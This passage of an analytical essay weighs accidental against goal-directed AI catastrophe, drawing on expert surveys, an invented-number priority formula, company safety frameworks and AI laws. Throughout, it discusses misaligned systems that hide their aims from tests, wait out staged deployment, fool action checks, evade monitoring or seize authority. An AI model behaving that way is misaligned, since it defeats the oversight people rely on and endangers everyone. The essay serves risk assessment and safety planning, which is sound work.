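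Bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware would limit how powerful systems become before they fail. Cappelen and colleagues list both among the policies that their argument might support. If such limits are possible, their argument is a reason to prefer them to safety work that only makes it easier to build more powerful systems.

How far the argument applies therefore depends on the safeguard. An automatic shutoff valve makes a laboratory accident less harmful without making the AI system that runs the laboratory more capable. But training a model until it stops misbehaving in tests makes people willing to give it more authority, so if it still has a harmful aim, it will be in a stronger position when it acts on it.

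## Which pathway deserves more attention in risk assessment

Researchers, companies and governments have to divide limited money and time for AI safety between the two pathways. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave AI mistakes out of their safety plan because they expect mistakes to be much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, predict that AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents and will be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

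### What each view assumes

Shah and colleagues argue that because a mistake involves no adversary, standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk. They expect it to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because they define "severe" as significant harm to humanity as a whole.

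The comparison with human mistakes is open to doubt because copies of one model can all make the same mistake on the same day, which people seldom do. A human mistake may also have caused the 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed 700,000 people by one estimate. The virus was almost identical to strains from about 1950, and many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The toll was far below Shah and colleagues' threshold, but it depended on which virus got out and had little to do with safety engineering.

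Shah and colleagues' plan leaves out mistakes but still covers the accidents that they class as misalignment. It also leaves out structural risks, because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create.

Hägele and colleagues rely on evidence that models' errors vary more from one attempt to the next as tasks get longer, and they assume this will remain true of much more capable systems. They conclude that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important, although their evidence might seem to favour more work on preventing accidents. If models do not easily develop stubborn goals of their own, the goals to worry about are the ones developers reward by mistake. This is close to Google DeepMind's advice, since Shah and colleagues' plan for misalignment starts with judging a model's behaviour more accurately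 so that training rewards the right things.

The prediction supports more work on accidents only if the most common failures also do the most damage. Suppose that 99 of every 100 serious AI failures are accidents, that one accident in a million kills everyone, and that one goal-directed failure in a thousand does. Goal-directed failures would then cause about ten times as much extinction risk as accidents, despite being 99 times rarer. Hägele and colleagues' prediction about what most failures will look like is therefore compatible with Shah and colleagues' view of which ones to work on.

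### What the experts' ratings show

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, in which experts rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the following five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Of these experts, 125 claimed expertise on AI pursuing its own goals, and 127 on AI that lacks capability or robustness, meaning it fails to work reliably under varying conditions.

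The average chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI pursuing its own goals was about 17% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 9% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. With those precautions, the figure for unreliable AI was between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and the five that stayed above 10% did not include unreliable AI. AI pursuing its own goals was therefore at most about four percentage points more likely to lead to catastrophe when precautions were taken, a much smaller gap than Shah and colleagues' reasoning would suggest.

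These ratings are weak evidence about extinction, though. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Unreliable software could cost $100 billion without killing anybody. The study acknowledges that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the threshold for different risks.

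Some experts also mixed the pathways. One, commenting on AI pursuing its own goals, imagined a system that runs laboratory experiments to solve a human problem and "creates a damaging virus that leaks and kills humanity". That leak would be an accident in the narrow sense used here. Dangerous capabilities received the highest catastrophic rating, 21.5% without further precautions, but that category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and system failure. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warn against adding the figures together because the categories overlap.

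According to the study, a large fall in a risk's rating, such as the one from 17% to 9%, might mean that the risk is easy to reduce, that people are already working on it, or only that its rating had further to fall. The fall is therefore not a reliable measure of how much good safety work could do. The researchers did not ask which precautions would work.

### Published estimates of extinction

Estimates of extinction are much lower on average, and most of them combine the pathways. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 0.38%. The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, and did not ask whether the AI would be pursuing a goal.

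A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues came closer to separating the pathways. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The difference probably reflects the wording and who happened to answer, which suggests that such estimates are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

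Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) builds its estimate from the ways humanity could survive. In one story, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In another, people ban the research. In the remaining two, powerful AI arrives, but either its goals keep it from destroying humanity or people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to. The chance of doom is the chance that all four stories fail. If each has an even chance of failing once the others have failed, that is

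0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%,

and if each has a 90% chance of failing, it is about 66%.

This method leaves out most accidents. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, the first story would have succeeded, but today's systems could still open the wrong valve in a laboratory. So could a system with excellent goals. Carlsmith's estimate also covers only AI systems that seek power. Forecasters have studied the goal-directed pathway far more, so published figures for accidents may be low partly because few people have studied them.

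### A formula for setting priorities

How much a pathway deserves extra effort depends on three quantities. Let P be the chance of a catastrophe of that kind, K the chance that it then kills everyone, and F the share of the danger that a given amount of extra effort could remove. The reduction in extinction risk is

P × K × F.

F must refer to the same extra spending on each pathway. The table uses only invented inputs to apply the formula to AI catastrophes this century that kill at least a million people.

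| | Goal-directed | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| P, chance of the catastrophe | 2% | 10% |
| K, chance that it then kills everyone | 25% | 0.1% |
| F, share that extra effort removes | 5% | 30% |
| **Reduction in extinction risk (P × K × F)** | **0.025%** | **0.003%** |
| D, average deaths if it happens | 4 billion | 200 million |
| **Expected lives saved (P × D × F)** | **4 million** | **6 million** |

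With these numbers, effort against goal-directed catastrophe removes about eight times as much extinction risk as effort against accidents. But with the same numbers, accidents come first if the aim is to prevent as many deaths as possible among people alive today, because accidents are more common and easier to prevent.

Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Suppose that somebody considers this loss as bad as L additional deaths. The expected benefit, in lives, is then P × F × (D + K × L), and the two pathways come out level when

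4,000,000 + 0.00025 × L = 6,000,000 + 0.00003 × L,

which gives an L of about 9 billion. Anyone who thinks that losing all future generations is worse than 9 billion deaths should put goal-directed catastrophe first again. Many philosophers would set L far higher, while others doubt that never being born is a loss to anyone and would set it near zero.

#### The input that matters most

The result for extinction depends heavily on K for accidents, the share of accidents that kill everyone, which the table sets at 0.1%. If K were 0.01%, effort against accidents would remove about one-eightieth as much extinction risk as effort against goal-directed systems. The two would remove equal amounts if K were 0.83%, and at 5% effort against accidents would remove six times as much. No other input for accidents has so much influence. For example, with K at 0.1%, even extra effort that prevented every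 accident would remove only 0.01% of extinction risk, less than the 0.025% for goal-directed catastrophe.

K for accidents is also among the hardest inputs to estimate. The RAND team found no way for nuclear war to kill everyone but could not rule out that a pandemic could. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that writers mostly describe extinction from AI in vague terms and seldom explain, step by step, how today's systems could threaten humanity. To compare the two pathways' importance for extinction, it would therefore be more informative to study how severe a few kinds of accident could become, such as the escape of a mirror organism, than to count how often ordinary AI systems fail.

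F, the share of the danger that the extra effort would remove, is probably the least certain input on the goal-directed side. If F were only 0.6% instead of 5%, the two pathways would rank equally. F could be that low if researchers' methods failed specifically on systems that hide their aims.

F for accidents may also be lower than it looks, because companies already have a strong commercial incentive to fix unreliable products, and another million dollars may achieve less where many millions have already been spent. That incentive is weaker for the largest accidents. A company loses no more from an accident that kills a billion people than from a smaller one that bankrupts it, so the market gives it little extra reason to prevent the larger one.

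### How one pathway can lead to the other

The formula treats the pathways as separate, but an accident could make a takeover easier. A faulty update might disable the monitoring on thousands of AI agents, and a system with a harmful aim could then act without having to evade it. A war or a widespread power failure might also leave too few people to manage food, electricity and policing. Governments might then put AI systems in charge of this work and later be unable to take the authority back.

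Suppose that 1% of the accidents in the table led to a goal-directed catastrophe in this way. Preventing accidents would then remove a further

10% × 1% × 25% × 30% = 0.0075%

of extinction risk, two and a half times as much as it removes directly. If the share were 3%, preventing accidents would do slightly more against extinction than working on goal-directed systems themselves. Even people who think that accidents almost never kill everyone may therefore have good reason to prevent the ones that would weaken human control.

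A mistake in training can also give a system a harmful goal. In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people rated highly, when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The model then learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which the raters had been told to rate lowest. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. The harm was trivial, and the model could not have resisted a correction, but a simple programming error had made it consistently do the opposite of what its makers wanted. Better checks on training code would belong in any plan against either pathway.

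A goal-directed system can also start a catastrophe in which the worst damage is accidental. An agent that breaks into a power company to get more computing time might unintentionally crash the grid and lose its own power supply. People might react to an attempted AI takeover by shutting down systems that hospitals and farms depend on.

A smaller accident could instead reduce goal-directed risk if it frightened people into acting, so it is hard to know whether a given accident would raise or lower that risk overall. The effect probably depends on what breaks. A failure that embarrasses a company but leaves its controls intact serves as a warning and does little damage, unlike one that destroys the controls.

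### Measures that help against both

Shah and colleagues name four remedies for AI mistakes: making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that verify an action is safe, and deploying systems in stages. Against misalignment, they propose training models better and, in case that fails, limiting the system's access and monitoring it closely, as one would an employee who might be a spy. Several of these measures help with both pathways, although not equally well.

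| Measure | Against accidents | Against goal-directed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI out of jobs with extreme stakes | Removes possible triggers | Leaves a harmful system with less power |
| Limiting what a system can access | Limits the damage from an error | Limits what the system can take over |
| Verifying actions before they take effect | Catches many errors | Works only if the system cannot fool the check |
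| Deploying in stages | Reveals faults while few people rely on the system | May miss a system that waits |
| Making AI more capable | Prevents many errors | Makes a system with a harmful aim more dangerous |
| Looking inside models for hidden aims | Has little direct effect | May find systems that behave well in tests |
| Storing food and preparing remote refuges | Helps survivors outlast the damage | Helps less if a system searches for survivors |

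Keeping AI out of the most dangerous jobs and limiting its access are attractive because neither requires knowing which pathway is more likely. The drawback is that people give up some of what AI could do for them. A country that refused to let AI run its early-warning radars, for example, might worry that a rival's AI would react faster.

The clearest conflict between reducing accidental risk and reducing goal-directed risk is over making AI more capable. Greater capability is a sensible remedy for mistakes, since a system that understands power grids better will overload fewer lines. But the same understanding would help a system with a harmful aim disable a grid. Somebody who worries only about accidents could therefore recommend a policy that increases the risk of a goal-directed catastrophe.

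### What company frameworks and laws assess

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Most began with dangerous capabilities. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company checks whether a model could do serious harm in the wrong hands and adds protections if it could. In September 2025, the company extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Neither framework had a separate category for large accidents, although tests of dangerous capabilities would catch some of the systems that could cause one.

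California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a similar emphasis. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or doing something without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An AI system that misread a sensor and released an organism by mistake would probably not meet this definition, however many people died. A slow failure across many companies would also fall outside it, because it would not be a single incident.

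European law covers more kinds of accident. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but it also lists unreliable performance as a model property that may create large risks. The AI Act sets standards of accuracy and robustness for AI in sensitive uses, including safety equipment in critical infrastructure. Those standards apply to one product at a time, so they could miss a flaw that many products share.

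Large companies outside the AI industry seem to think more about unreliable AI than about misalignment. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies for acknowledgements of the 24 risks in the Delphi study. Unreliable AI was acknowledged by 18% of the companies and misalignment by only 2%. Of the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI, only two mentioned misalignment, while 11 mentioned discrimination. Companies may manage risks they don't discuss publicly, and the sample left out several leading AI developers because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The companies that mention unreliable AI are also presumably thinking of lost customers and lawsuits rather than a failure that spreads around the world.

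Existing rules therefore tend not to cover very large accidents. Frontier safety rules concentrate on weapons, crime and loss of control, while product rules deal with failures of one system at a time. Regulators could ask developers how many critical services depend on one model and what would happen if every copy failed on the same day. This would narrow the gap in coverage without requiring regulators to decide which pathway is more dangerous.

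### The case for putting structural causes first

Krueger and others would say that this comparison overlooks a cause the two pathways share, which is competition between companies. A company racing its rivals has less time to test whether its system is reliable and to find out what goals the system is pursuing. Slowing the race, or making companies pay for the risks they impose on others, could reduce both dangers.

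Some of the Delphi experts made a similar argument. One called competition between AI developers "upstream to many of the risks" on the list. Another thought that only governments and other rule-making bodies could efficiently defuse this competition, particularly between countries. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. Their estimate fell to 7% with pragmatic precautions, one of the largest drops in the study.

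The invented numbers show how strong this argument could be. If the same extra effort went into reducing competitive pressure, and this made both kinds of catastrophe 10% less likely, it would remove

10% × (2% × 25% + 10% × 0.1%) ≈ 0.051%

of extinction risk. That is about twice what the effort achieves against goal-directed systems alone. It would also save an expected 10 million lives, compared with 6 million for work on accidents. Structural work would come first on both counts as long as it made the catastrophes at least 6% less likely.

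The main doubt is whether it could do that. An AI company can test its model for another month, but it cannot make its competitors wait too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes how a developer that slows down bears the losses itself, while most of the safety benefit goes to everybody else. Companies also have little reason to raise the subject. Saeri and colleagues found that none of the 100 largest companies publicly acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk of AI.

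Ending the race between AI companies would not be enough by itself. A single company with no rivals and plenty of time could still train a system with a harmful goal if nobody knew how to detect such goals. It could also put the same flawed model in charge of every power grid, with no competing models to fall back on.

Structural and technical work also depend on each other. A law that requires developers to show that a system is safe has little effect if nobody can tell whether the evidence is sound. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that alignment research could let governments set rules for AI behavior that developers would be able to follow. But technical methods don't help if a company skips them under pressure to release its model sooner.
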